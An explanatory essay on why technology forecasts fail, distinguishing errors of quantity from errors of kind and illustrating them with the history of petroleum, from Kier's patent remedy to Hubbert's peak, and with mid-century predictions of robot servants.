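# Failed technology forecasts: errors of quantity, errors of kind, and what they imply for forecasting AI

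## What a technology forecast claims and how it can be wrong

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and methods people will have, when they will have them and what difference they will make. People have done it in some form for more than a century, but according to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, it became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed such technologies for the Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, later developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see an anonymous summary of one another's answers between rounds.

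Many technology forecasts have failed, in different ways. Nineteenth-century sellers offered petroleum as a cure for nearly every illness, and people in the twentieth century expected mechanical servants by about 1960. Whether such failures tell us anything about current forecasts of artificial intelligence depends on what went wrong in each. Separating a forecast into its parts helps us see that.

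### Five claims in one sentence

The National Academies chapter defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something with a useful purpose. Most of what a forecast claims falls under five headings: the function (what the technology achieves), the form (the device or method that achieves it), the date, the size (how many, how fast, how cheap) and the effects on how people live. The chapter's definition leaves out effects on society, but public forecasts make many claims about them, and *Failed technology futures* (Geels and Smit, 2000) focuses on them in its historical survey of how people had expected information technology to affect traffic.

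Suppose an engineer writes in 1950: "By 1970, pneumatic tubes will carry hot dinners from central kitchens to 1,000 apartment blocks, and architects will stop drawing kitchens in new flats." This invented forecast has five parts, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other four are right.

| Claim | The engineer's prediction | An outcome in which only this claim fails | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
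| Function | Hot dinners reach people's homes | The tubes reach 1,000 blocks by 1970, but residents use them for post and laundry. They eat in canteens, and architects drop the kitchen anyway | Kind |
| Form | Pneumatic tubes | Vans bring the dinners | Kind |
| Date | 1970 | All of it happens, in 1985 | Quantity |
| Size | 1,000 blocks | The tubes reach 100 blocks by 1970 | Quantity |
| Effects | New flats have no kitchens | The dinners arrive as predicted, and architects go on drawing kitchens because families want somewhere to sit | Kind |

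The canteen story is contrived, because a technology's effects usually depend on its function. In real forecasts, several claims tend to fail together.

A forecaster makes an **error of quantity** by predicting the right technology and use but getting the date, size, speed or cost wrong. An **error of kind** is a mistake about what form a technology will take, what people will use it for or how it will affect society. One forecast can contain both.

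### Why only one of the errors has a unit

Errors of quantity can be measured in years or as a ratio. If the dinners arrive in 1985, the engineer was off by fifteen years. If the tubes reach 100 blocks against a forecast of 1,000, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1,000 / 100 = 10. The two measures often describe the same mistake. Suppose the number of connected blocks doubles every five years. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, or about seventeen years, so a forecast that is ten times too high is also about seventeen years too early. If the event never happens, we can only give a minimum error, which is the number of years since the predicted date.

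These errors can be enormous. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. In a 1962 essay, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly one ton (abridged in Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). Clarke wrote that Campbell had done the mathematics correctly but had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the ground. Clarke's figure was also an estimate, since nobody had yet made the trip, but it implies that Campbell was wrong by a factor of roughly a million about a machine whose function and form he had described correctly.

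Errors of kind have no similar measure. If a forecast predicted pneumatic tubes and people used vans instead, no unit measures how far off it was, and nobody can say whether predicting conveyor belts would have been closer. A panel could rate such errors from one to ten, but the ratings would be the panel's opinion. Anyone who averages forecasting errors across many technologies is therefore averaging errors of quantity, and either leaves out errors of kind or counts each one simply as a miss.

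### The label depends on the description

Whether a forecaster made an error of quantity or an error of kind can depend on which of their sentences a later reader quotes. Suppose an enthusiast with a single picture of the future wrote both "machines will do housework" and "a metal butler will do housework". Washing machines and vacuum cleaners go a long way towards making the first sentence true, and the remaining dispute is about quantity, meaning how much housework machines do and how soon. Those appliances don't make the second sentence any truer, because it predicted the wrong form of machine, which is an error of kind.

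This is the main difficulty with the distinction. A critic can turn a failed forecast into a late success by describing it loosely enough, or find an error in a successful one by describing it in enough detail. In another chapter of 1962, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, Clarke quoted the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon on fast ships with a crew of one, chariots without animals and instruments of flying, and declared that "everything in it has come true". He credited Bacon with predicting flight but ignored the mechanism, in which the flyer was to sit in his machine and beat the air with artificial wings, as birds do. Bacon also gave no date, so his forecast could not be wrong about timing.

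To keep such judgements consistent, we can first state the function as narrowly as the forecaster's own words allow, and then ask whether the named form delivered it. If it did, any remaining mistake about date, size, speed or cost is an error of quantity. If something else delivered the function, or the form arrived but was used for something else, the forecaster made an error of kind. If neither the function nor the form has arrived, the forecast is late so far, and nobody can yet tell whether lateness is its only error. Effects need a separate check, because a technology can arrive exactly as predicted but change people's lives in a different way.

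A forecast can be wrong about the form a technology takes even when people get what the forecaster promised. Theodore Levitt described the seller's version of this mistake in 1960 as "marketing myopia", the habit of overlooking a different technology that serves the same need. *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) gives the example of European national railways that did not see low-cost airlines as competitors. It also discusses the flying car. If the flying car's function is to get people across a congested city, another technology may do so first. Participants in earlier focus groups pointed out that the automation a flying car requires would probably solve many congestion problems if used in ordinary cars, though nobody has observed this yet.

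Applying the rule requires judging how broadly to define the function. Someone who wanted a metal butler may have wanted clean floors, but he may also have wanted a servant to give orders to, which a dishwasher can't provide. If the forecaster's words don't settle this, it is reasonable to consider who was going to act on the forecast. The National Academies chapter judges a forecast by whether people make better decisions with it than without it. By that test, the forecast that dinners would arrive by tube would have helped a stove manufacturer even if vans delivered them instead, because demand for kitchen stoves would fall either way. But a manufacturer of pneumatic tubes who relied on the same forecast would have gone bankrupt.

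### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted bad predictions into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In the text at Fabius Maximus, a failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. Campbell is one example. Another is the astronomer Simon Newcomb. At the start of the twentieth century, around the time the Wright brothers were building a practical flying machine, he argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce one.

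A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but the decisive ones are still undiscovered, and he does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical make-up of the stars, but astronomers later determined it from starlight with the spectroscope. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked people who expected to harness the energy of the atom. He died in 1937, and five years later a team in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction using uranium fission, a process he had not known about.

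Failures of nerve are often errors of quantity. Campbell's was, and so was that of the astronomer William H. Pickering, who accepted the aeroplane but thought it would never be fast and would carry at most one or two passengers across the Atlantic, at a price only a yacht owner could afford. Failures of imagination do not correspond to errors of kind in the same way, because Clarke sorted forecasters by the cause of their mistake, while quantity and kind describe its content. Comte and Rutherford, for example, denied that a function was possible at all, rather than expecting the wrong device or the wrong use. A flat denial names no form, so there is little to apply the classifying rule to, and the nearest fit is an error of date with "never" in place of a year. Newcomb's denial would be classified the same way, although Clarke traced it to a different cause.

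Clarke did not keep to his own definition either. In a talk of about 1970, he told of a chief engineer of the British post office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys, and he called this a "failure of imagination". But the telephone already existed, so nothing remained to be discovered. As Clarke tells it, the engineer did not foresee how the telephone would change business and social life, which is an error of kind about effects.

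A larger gap is that both of Clarke's failures are errors of pessimists, so neither covers the dinner tubes and the metal butler, which people expected and did not get. Clarke thought that too much imagination was "much rarer than too little", but he based this on cases he had picked himself, and he was a campaigner for space flight who admitted to enjoying the words "I told you so". His collection shows that experts can be absurdly timid, but not how often they are.

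### Amara's law

Optimists can appeal to Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978, while Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that Amara's colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating in 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted as a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. The law is best read as professional folk wisdom, since nobody derived it from a count of forecasts.

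In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein gives the two halves of the law different causes. In the short run, forecasters overlook friction such as purchasing procedures, compatibility checks, training and users' existing routines. This friction delays adoption, so the forecast is wrong in quantity. In the long run, people overcome the friction and thousands of firms and users experiment at once, with combined consequences that no single person could have foreseen, so the forecast is wrong in kind. Greenstein's example is digital music. MP3 compression worked well from the start and the file-sharing service Napster showed that there was demand, but the licences and payment systems for a legal business did not exist. Over the next two decades, streaming changed how people make, find and pay for music, as well as how it is delivered.

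The roboticist Brooks (2017) uses GPS to show that people can expect a technology too soon and still underestimate its long-term effects. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its forces could bomb precisely. GPS was first used operationally in 1991, and the military did not generally accept it until the early 2000s. Runners, farmers, airlines and electricity grids now depend on it. Whether this was an error of kind is debatable. Planners who expected GPS to guide bombs were right about the use but expected it too soon. They made an error of kind only if they meant that this would be its only use.

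Amara's law also matches the two errors only loosely, because people can underestimate the long run in quantity alone. They might expect too few computers, for example, while being right about what computers do. The larger problem is that Amara gave no dates. Brooks asks how long the long term is, and he grants that people do not underestimate every technology. Without a date, a believer can always say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run, so no outcome counts against the law.

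### The terms of scoring

Dates and definitions matter just as much for single forecasts. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a Senate committee that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Clarke counted Bush's statement as a failure of nerve, but a lenient judge could count twelve years as "many" and call the forecast correct. Bush gave no **resolution criteria**, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast came true.

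With such criteria a judge can calculate a **hit rate**, the share of judged forecasts that came true, usually by the stated date. Forecasts too vague to judge are left out. If someone makes 100 forecasts, 40 are too vague and 30 of the other 60 come true, the hit rate is 50 per cent, though only 30 of the 100 are known successes. A hit rate also ignores how wrong the misses were. A forecast of dinners delivered by tube scores zero whether the service starts a year late or never starts. Finally, a hit rate covers only what somebody predicted. *What we got wrong*, a review of past foresight from the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS), is limited in the same way, because it deals with expected events that never came and sets aside surprises such as Brexit and the Arab Spring.

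The **horizon** is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, which was twenty years for the dinner tubes. Far more can intervene in twenty years than in two, so comparing one forecaster's hit rate on two-year forecasts with another's on twenty-year forecasts is weak evidence of who is better.

A **reference class** is the group of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate its chances. People often neglect to do this for their own work. *The planning fallacy or how I ever get anything done* (Conversable Economist, 2021) quotes a passage observing that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after long experience of missing their deadlines. The remedy is to look at how similar projects turned out, but deciding which projects are similar is hard. The 1950 engineer could have compared his tubes with earlier pneumatic networks,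 other food delivery services or other inventions meant to replace the kitchen. Each class might give a different estimate, and there is no formula for choosing the right class.

A **selection effect** is a distortion that arises because some forecasts are more likely than others to be recorded, remembered or quoted. Clarke complained of the "remarkably selective memories" of scientists who had called space flight impossible and later claimed to have believed in it all along. Amara's law has a similar weakness, because it is usually illustrated with technologies that survived, such as GPS, the internet and digital music. Van der Duin and colleagues list technologies that fell short of high hopes, including the airship, cold fusion and the Wankel engine. Anyone who looks only at the survivors will find long-run effects that people underestimated, whether or not such underestimation is common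 among new technologies in general.

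## Petroleum as medicine, lamp fuel and motor fuel

Petroleum succeeded, so we cannot learn from its history how often new technologies disappoint, but we can see several ways of being wrong about one that succeeds. Over about a century, a salesman promised that oil would cure the sick, a chemist measured how brightly it burned, promoters guessed who would buy it and geologists calculated when it would run out. Of these, people now quote only the salesman's promise as a failed prediction.

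### Seneca oil and Kier's remedy

Samuel Kier was a Pittsburgh businessman whose family owned salt wells at Tarentum, twenty miles north of the city. The wells brought up oil along with the brine, and around 1850 Kier began to bottle the oil and sell it as medicine.

He was joining an old trade. The Seneca people of western Pennsylvania had long skimmed oil from creeks and springs and used it as a salve. General William Irvine wrote in a 1785 report, quoted by the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, that Native people and some whites credited the oil with many cures, especially of rheumatic pains and old ulcers. Settlers took up the remedy and called it Seneca oil. To gather it, they dug a shallow pit where oil bubbled up, let it collect on top of the water and threw in a blanket, which soaked up the oil but not the water.

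The early petroleum trade was tiny. In *Petroleum*, his history from the 1860s, the clergyman Eaton estimated that a pint lasted most families a year. One early settler recalled buying all the oil the region produced, which never exceeded sixteen barrels a year. Eaton also tells of a Yankee who could find no buyer for his Seneca oil in Pittsburgh. He sent a friend round the druggists one evening to ask anxiously for some, and sold his stock the next morning.

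According to the American Chemical Society's *The Development of the Pennsylvania Oil Industry* (2009), Kier's wife was taking American Medicinal Oil for a serious illness, and Kier thought it resembled the oil in his wells. A chemical analysis showed that the two were identical. He sold his own oil in half-pint bottles for 50 cents each. His advertisement *Petroleum, or Rock Oil. A natural remedy!* recommended it for scrofula, gout, bronchitis, diarrhoea, corns and toothache, among many other ailments. AM's *The Oily Swindlers of the Pennsylvania Boom*, an archive publisher's account of the same advertisement, adds cholera, deafness and total blindness. Customers were to rub the oil on, swallow it or pour it into the affected part. Kier also sent out a fleet of painted wagons, each with a medicine man, according to EBSCO's *First U.S. Petroleum Refinery Is Built*.

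Sources disagree about when Kier began selling petroleum as a remedy. PA-Roots' *Petroleum in Days Before Drake* describes a label from a bottle of his oil sold in 1848. The Historical Society of Pennsylvania gives 1849 and the American Chemical Society 1852, while two catalogues date Kier's advertisement to about 1850 and about 1851. A biographical sketch, *SAMUEL M. KIER (1813-1874)*, describes him as pumping oil to keep up with demand by 1845, but also as looking for other uses for the oil in 1842, before the remedy existed. If the label's date is right, the American Chemical Society's date is too late.

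They also disagree about how well the remedy sold. AM states that it "certainly sold well", but EBSCO calls the medical market "not great", and the American Chemical Society reports that Kier's wells produced more oil than he could sell. These accounts may be compatible, because Kier could have sold many bottles and still had barrels left over. At 50 cents a half-pint, he was charging $8 a gallon, an excellent price for a waste product. But a barrel of about 40 gallons filled more than 600 bottles, and if a family used a pint a year, one barrel would supply 320 families.

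### Lamp oil

Kier sent a sample of the surplus to James Curtis Booth, a chemist in Philadelphia, who suggested distilling it for lighting. Crude oil is a mixture of compounds that boil at different temperatures, so a refiner can heat it slowly, condense the vapours and collect the compounds separately. Kier built a one-barrel still in Pittsburgh and sold the product as "carbon oil" at $1.50 a gallon. No existing lamp suited it, so he experimented with burners that let in more air. The oil gave a clear light but smelled unpleasant, and it sold well enough that he built a still five times as large.

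A gallon of lamp oil sold for less than a fifth of what a gallon of medicine did. But people needed light every evening, and the whale oil they burned in their lamps was becoming expensive. Manufacturers had already begun making a substitute, coal oil, by heating certain kinds of coal. One brand was called Kerosene, a name later used for the petroleum product.

The promoters of the first oil company were less sure which market to aim for. Giddens (1941) prints their letters in *The Beginnings of the Petroleum Industry*. In 1853 a doctor from Titusville, a village on Oil Creek, took a bottle of the local oil to Dartmouth College. A chemistry professor there said it was valuable, but thought it could hardly become a commercial product because nobody could collect enough. George Bissell, a New York lawyer, saw the same bottle a few weeks later and wondered whether petroleum could be used in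 place of coal oil. Yet in September 1854 one of his associates wrote that lubrication was "the trumpet to blow the loudest" and the use the partners valued most.

Investors in New Haven wanted a scientific analysis of the oil before they bought shares, so the promoters hired Benjamin Silliman Jr., professor of chemistry at Yale. He heated the oil to successively higher temperatures and collected what came off at each stage. He then burned the refined oil in a lamp and compared its light with that of other fuels using a photometer, an instrument that measures brightness. The oil equalled or surpassed most of them. Silliman ranked lighting first among the oil's uses, and he also considered it as a raw material for illuminating gas, a lubricant that did not turn gummy, and a source of paraffin for candles.

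Silliman's report, dated 16 April 1855, anticipated most of the methods that refiners later adopted, according to an editor who reread it after sixteen years of industrial experience. Wright (2024) quotes the editor in *Benjamin Silliman*, a memoir first published in 1911. Silliman had also noticed that prolonged heat breaks heavy oils into lighter ones, a process that refiners call cracking.

Silliman was not a neutral judge. *Oil on the Brain*, the opening chapter of Daniel Yergin's oil history *The Prize*, quotes him promising his clients early in the work that the result would meet their expectations. Like Kier, he also had money at stake in what he claimed for the oil. He billed his clients $526.08, according to the Petroleum History Institute's *Chemical Report Of Seep Oil*, and later in 1855 became president of the reorganised company. But anyone with a lamp could check Silliman's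 main result in an evening, while a customer whose cough cleared up after a dose of Kier's oil could not know whether it would have cleared up anyway.

Giddens calls the report a turning point because it removed many doubts about the oil's value, although investors still hesitated over New York's liability laws. Supply remained the main problem. The company's trenches yielded a few barrels in a season, and the buyers sold the oil as medicine.

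Edwin Drake, a former railway conductor whom the investors sent to Titusville, solved that by drilling for oil as others drilled for salt water. Oil rose in his well on 27 August 1859, when the drill had reached 69 feet. Invention & Technology's *Petroleum* puts Titusville's entire output before then at around 10 gallons a day, and Drake's well produced about 400. The first newspaper notice, reproduced in ExplorePAHistory's *Earliest Newspaper Account of Edwin Drake's Discovery of Oil, September 13, 1859*, predicted 1,000 to 1,200 gallons a day once a larger pump arrived. By the end of 1860, 74 wells around Oil Creek were yielding 1,165 barrels a day, and production in 1862 reached three million barrels. The Dartmouth professor had been right about the oil's value but wrongly assumed that people would go on gathering it from the surface.

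### Gasoline

The producers now had more oil than they could sell. Thomas Gale, who lived near Oil Creek, wrote in an 1860 pamphlet that petroleum would be "good for the same that other oils are good for". He suggested greasing wool, making paint, lighting railway carriages and fuelling steam engines, but he considered lighting its "grand office". Drake travelled to Chicago, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh to sell petroleum as a lubricant. A Chicago machinist liked it but reported that others objected to the smell, and advised him to first distil off the volatile part for burning.

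Gale was right about lighting for half a century. Kerosene drove out its competitors and remained the best-selling petroleum product in the United States until 1911, when, according to Invention & Technology, gasoline overtook it. Gasoline was a nuisance for much of that time. It boils at a lower temperature than kerosene, so it comes off first in the still, and refiners often burned it as waste. In the 1880s electric light began to replace the kerosene lamp and threatened the whole industry. The motor car then created a demand for the gasoline that refiners had been throwing away.

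Under the classifying rule, anyone who expected lighting to remain oil's main business made an error of kind, since the product arrived but people came to use it mainly for something else. Silliman and Gale are hard to blame for this, because Nikolaus Otto didn't build his four-stroke engine until 1876 and Karl Benz didn't patent his motor car until 1886, about thirty years after Silliman's report. Silliman and Gale's mistake comes close to what Clarke called a failure of imagination. It also did little harm to the people who acted on the forecast. A refiner who built a kerosene works in 1865 had decades to earn back his money, and he already owned the equipment for making gasoline.

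### Was the cure-all a forecast?

Kier's advertisement that his oil cured cholera was mostly a claim about what the oil already did, not a forecast. A doctor could in principle have tested it that year on two groups of patients, whereas a forecast concerns something that nobody can observe yet. If we counted the advertisement as a failed forecast, we would also have to count the claims made for every quack remedy.

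Kier's publicity contained one real forecast, a promise in a circular that people would use petroleum as a remedy for as long as they suffered from disease. He set no date by which it could be proved false, and he worded it so loosely that a defender could claim it has come true. In 1872 the chemist Robert Chesebrough patented Vaseline, a petroleum jelly that he purified from the waxy residue of oil wells, and people still put it on minor burns and chapped skin. Purified mineral oil is a laxative, which fits the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's remark that travellers once drank crude oil as a variation on castor oil. Manufacturers also make the ingredients of many drugs from petroleum, including the phenol used to make aspirin.

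These successes partly support the old trade in Seneca oil, which people rubbed on cuts, burns and sores. They give much less support to Kier, who forecast that sick people would recover by swallowing crude oil straight from the well. Crude oil does not cure them, and aspirin made from petroleum is a different substance that does not cure cholera or blindness either. His forecast was correct only if it is read broadly enough to mean that petroleum would be useful in medicine.

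The story is therefore weak evidence about forecasting. We have no sign that informed people in 1850 compared the possible futures of petroleum and settled on medicine. Kier was looking for other uses within a few years, and Bissell's group was arguing about lamps and machinery. The case does illustrate a habit, which Gale made explicit, of looking for a new material's uses among those of similar materials. This habit led Kier to the medicine his wife was taking and Drake to the machine shops. It also led Bissell to coal oil, and he was right, but it could not have led anyone to the motor car.

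### Forecasts that the oil would run out

Once people knew what oil was for, they began to forecast how much of it there would be. In 1860 and 1861 many coal-oil manufacturers believed that underground supplies of petroleum would soon run out. Then in the spring of 1861 drillers struck wells that flowed without a pump, some at several thousand barrels a day, and the price collapsed. The manufacturers found it cheaper to switch to refining petroleum than to compete with it, and nearly all of them had done so by the end of the Civil War.

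Silliman made the opposite kind of forecast after visiting California in the 1860s, arguing that the state would produce abundant oil if people extracted it by a different method from Pennsylvania's. Critics attacked him vehemently, according to a memoir by Wright, who plainly admired him. By the beginning of the twentieth century, California had become the country's largest oil producer.

Government geologists then took up the warnings. In 1909 David Day of the US Geological Survey calculated that American oil would be gone by about 1935 if production kept growing as it had. Ten years later David White, the Survey's chief geologist, estimated that fewer than 7 billion barrels remained and that output might peak within a few years. American wells had produced that amount by the end of 1929. Annual output was by then more than double the 1919 level, and the huge East Texas field was still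 undiscovered. Both men had reasoned carefully from the fields and methods they knew, but they were wrong about the amount, which is an error of quantity.

The geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, made the most famous forecast of this kind. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, a paper that he presented to an oil industry meeting in 1956, he predicted when American production would peak. His method was simple. Production of a finite resource starts at zero, rises, and must eventually return to zero. If P(t) is production in year t and Q is the total that people will ever extract, the area under the production curve has to equal that total:

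∫ P(t) dt = Q

The early part of the curve and an assumed value for Q therefore limit how the rest can be drawn. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, it peaks when half of Q is gone.

Hubbert used two estimates of the total oil the United States would ever produce, 150 billion and 200 billion barrels. By 1956 the country had produced about 52 billion barrels and was adding roughly 2.6 billion a year. If production peaks when half the total has been extracted, the smaller estimate leaves (75 − 52) / 2.6, or about 9 years, which puts the peak around 1965. The same calculation for the larger estimate gives 1974, or somewhat earlier if annual production keeps growing, and Hubbert's own curve peaked at about 1970. He noted that the extra 50 billion barrels, which he compared to eight more East Texas fields, would delay the peak by only about five years. His argument was strong because critics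 could dispute his estimate by a third and hardly change the date.

American oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, about 17 per cent above the top of Hubbert's higher curve. Output then declined much as he had drawn it and stayed close to the curve into the 1990s. That curve assumed a total of 200 billion barrels, which Hubbert considered generous. He thought 150 billion was better supported, but that assumption put the peak five years too early, which people who celebrate the forecast usually forget. Even so, the result was remarkable for a forecast made fourteen years ahead.

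Output fell to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008, then began to rise. Oil companies had long known that shale and similar dense rocks contained oil, but it would not flow into an ordinary vertical well fast enough to be profitable. Drillers learned to turn the well sideways and run it through the layer of rock for a mile or more. They then pumped in water at high pressure to crack the rock, with sand to hold the cracks open so that the oil could flow out. Annual production passed the 1970 record in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration puts it at 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024 and about 13.6 million in 2025, roughly 40 per cent above the 1970 peak.

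Hubbert expected improvements in extraction to come slowly and make the decline after the peak gentler, but he did not expect them to produce a second, higher peak. His equation still holds, since the area under the curve must equal the total, Q. But Q depends on how much oil drillers can extract at a price people will pay, as well as on how much is in the ground, and the new method raised it. The United States has now produced well over 200 billion barrels, more than the larger of Hubbert's estimates of what it would ever produce.

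Hubbert made an error of quantity, but its cause was a change in how oil was extracted. No one could have foreseen that change from the production figures up to 1956. A refinery owner who relied on Hubbert's curve in 1975 would have planned sensibly for about thirty years and then badly underestimated American supply. This one case proves little about extrapolation in general, which researchers have tested statistically on many technologies.

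## Robots expected by about 1960

People were waiting for robots decades before anyone built a useful one, whereas nobody in 1850 was waiting for petroleum. They already wanted robots to cook, clean, drive and work in factories, and most of them pictured a machine with a head, two arms and two legs. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in a 1920 play, and journalists came to use it for almost anything that moved by itself.

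"Mechanical servants by about 1960" fairly summarizes what many people expected, but it is hard to trace to any text of the period. The best-known forecast for 1960, General Motors' Futurama exhibit, was about roads. Many forecasters of robot servants gave no date, and those who did chose years such as 1965 or 1975.

### Showpieces, stories and forecasts

Some of the robots that now illustrate failed forecasts were publicity stunts. In June 1924 the magazine *Practical Electrics* predicted robots in shops, railway stations and office buildings, and showed one sitting in a chair with a newspaper. According to Gizmodo Australia, this robot was a dummy with a microphone and a loudspeaker inside, and a man on the floor above controlled it.

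In 1927 the electrical company Westinghouse built its own mechanical man, Televox, around a working device for switching on appliances by telephone. According to Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, the owner telephoned home, and Televox lifted the receiver and buzzed. The owner then blew a note on a pitch pipe, which set a tuned reed vibrating at the other end of the line. The reed triggered an electronic tube, which operated a relay that could switch on an oven. The human figure played no part in this, and Westinghouse's demonstrators sometimes travelled without it and cut a new one out of cardboard when they arrived. Televox's descendant Elektro, nearly seven feet tall, smoked and obeyed spoken commands at the 1939 New York World's Fair, though it may only have counted the words.

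Other dated depictions of robots came from fiction. Black Gate's *We Buy Us a Robot* (2018) retells a story set in 1950 that appeared in an American Sunday supplement in 1933. A couple replace their creaking household robot with a new model that has emotions and costs as much as a car. The new robot begins to read poetry. The story is a comedy, so it shouldn't count as a forecast.

A news item from November 1929 may not have been about robots, although Gizmodo's *World of Robots (1929)* presents it as a prediction that they would enslave humanity by 1950. In the item, the Institute of Industrial Welfare expects the world of 1950 to be "a place of mechanical men". It also expects skill to vanish from industry and men to become slaves of machines, working ceaselessly for mass production, and it hopes to develop "leisure skill" instead. The mechanical men may therefore have been human workers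 doing repetitive jobs, in which case the institute was forecasting the effects of the assembly line.

*Here come the Robots!* (Lobsenz and Lobsenz, 2014), a February 1950 newspaper article later reprinted in a trade magazine, reported that Norbert Wiener expected people to be producing humanoid slaves within 25 years. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The 25-year figure is the reporters' paraphrase, but they quoted him directly on the need to start considering how to use such slaves.

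In 1957 the magazine *Mechanix Illustrated* promised household robots even sooner. The blogger at brainwagon remembers the title as "You'll Own Robot Slaves by 1965!" and recalls wondering in 1970, aged six, why he didn't have one. In 1959 the same magazine showed a "Mechanical Maid" from the electronics company RCA. Gizmodo's *The Roomba Foretold in 1959 Magazine* describes it as a low box that cleaned the floor at the push of a button and then returned to its niche to get ready for the next job.

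The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was more cautious. In a *Parade* article of January 1959, which Gizmodo's *Will robots make people obsolete? (1959)* reprints, he imagined robot butlers and maids, but only if somebody invented a robot brain as complex and as small as a human one. In a passage from August 1964, which The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) quotes, he predicted that robots in 2014 would be "neither common nor very good" and that a large, clumsy robot housemaid might be a prime exhibit at a world's fair.

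| Made | Forecast | Date named | What existed at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Futurama: motorways on which radio keeps cars apart | 1960 | Motorways without radio control |
| 1950 | Wiener, as reported: humanoid slaves in production | 1975 | Robot arms in factories, no humanoid servants |
| 1957 | *Mechanix Illustrated*: robot slaves for its readers | 1965 | Dishwashers and washing machines |
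| 1964 | Asimov: robots exist but are neither common nor very good | 2014 | Robot vacuum cleaners in millions of homes, few humanoids |

### What arrived

Dishwashers and washing machines are older than many of the forecasts of a robot servant, so they should not be counted as fulfilling them. In 1950 the Lobsenzes listed automatic dishwashers among the "robot-like" devices already in use, along with self-defrosting refrigerators and garage doors that opened when headlights struck them. People who knew about dishwashers still expected servants, presumably because somebody had to clear the table and load the machine. When Wiener and *Mechanix Illustrated* made their forecasts, appliances already did part of the housework, and the forecasts were about the rest.

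Vacuuming has since been automated too, by a machine that looks nothing like a butler. iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner on wheels, in 2002. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of iRobot's founders, says in a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that 55 million of the company's cleaning robots are in people's homes. This makes RCA's maid the best of the household forecasts, with the right function and nearly the right form. The forecast gave no date, so it could not be wrong about timing.

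Robots that tidy, carry, cook and load the dishwasher have not arrived, in human shape or any other. Under the classifying rule, the promise for 1965 is therefore 61 years late so far. The human shape was a mistake for cleaning floors and for factory work, but we don't yet know whether it was also a mistake for these jobs.

Factory robots came much closer to the expected date. In 1961 General Motors put the first Unimate to work at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. It was a single heavy arm on a fixed base, and it repeated a stored sequence of movements. Anyone who expected machines to take over hot, repetitive factory jobs by about 1960 was almost exactly right about when the first machine would start work.

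Judging the forecasts by when the first robot appeared is generous, though, because magazines had predicted large numbers of them. Make:'s *The ROBOTS are coming!* quotes a 1953 *Mechanix Illustrated* article that told readers "a horde of mechanical men" was invading civilisation. Robots took decades to spread. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at a record 5 million, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (IFR, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones during the year. The total includes only reprogrammable arms and similar manipulators that move in at least three axes, so it excludes dishwashers and vacuum cleaners. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 robots for commercial services in 2025, which the federation counts separately. The largest group of these, about 117,000, moved goods.

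In *A Whole World of Metal Men?*, published in Black Gate, Steve Carper, a historian of robots in popular culture, suggests why so many writers gave the machines bodies. He discusses a 1937 newspaper fantasy in which the lowest class of robots pushed buttons and ran lifts. The writer had taken the jobs of his day and replaced each worker with a robot. Engineers instead eliminated the lift operator's job by changing the lift so that passengers could work it themselves.

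### Moravec's paradox

Seeing and moving proved harder to automate than calculating. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The usual explanation is that animals evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, and our brains do this work without our noticing. Arithmetic is a recent invention that we do slowly and consciously, so it feels harder. If we judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes us, we will rank these tasks in the wrong order.

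The Lobsenzes' article shows how this misled people in 1950. Their evidence that the age of robots had come was mostly machines that calculated: a ten-ton calculator at Harvard, a machine that never lost at noughts and crosses, and another that beat every opponent at Nim. After these, a machine that did housework seemed a small advance. Wiener told them that a true mechanical brain would need to be as big as the tallest skyscraper and could use up the whole output of Niagara Falls, yet he expected humanoid slaves within 25 years. He seems to have assumed that a servant could manage with far less than a brain. Asimov drew a similar inference in 1964 after computers at an IBM exhibit translated Russian. He reasoned that if machines were already so clever, fifty years should be enough to produce a robot housemaid.

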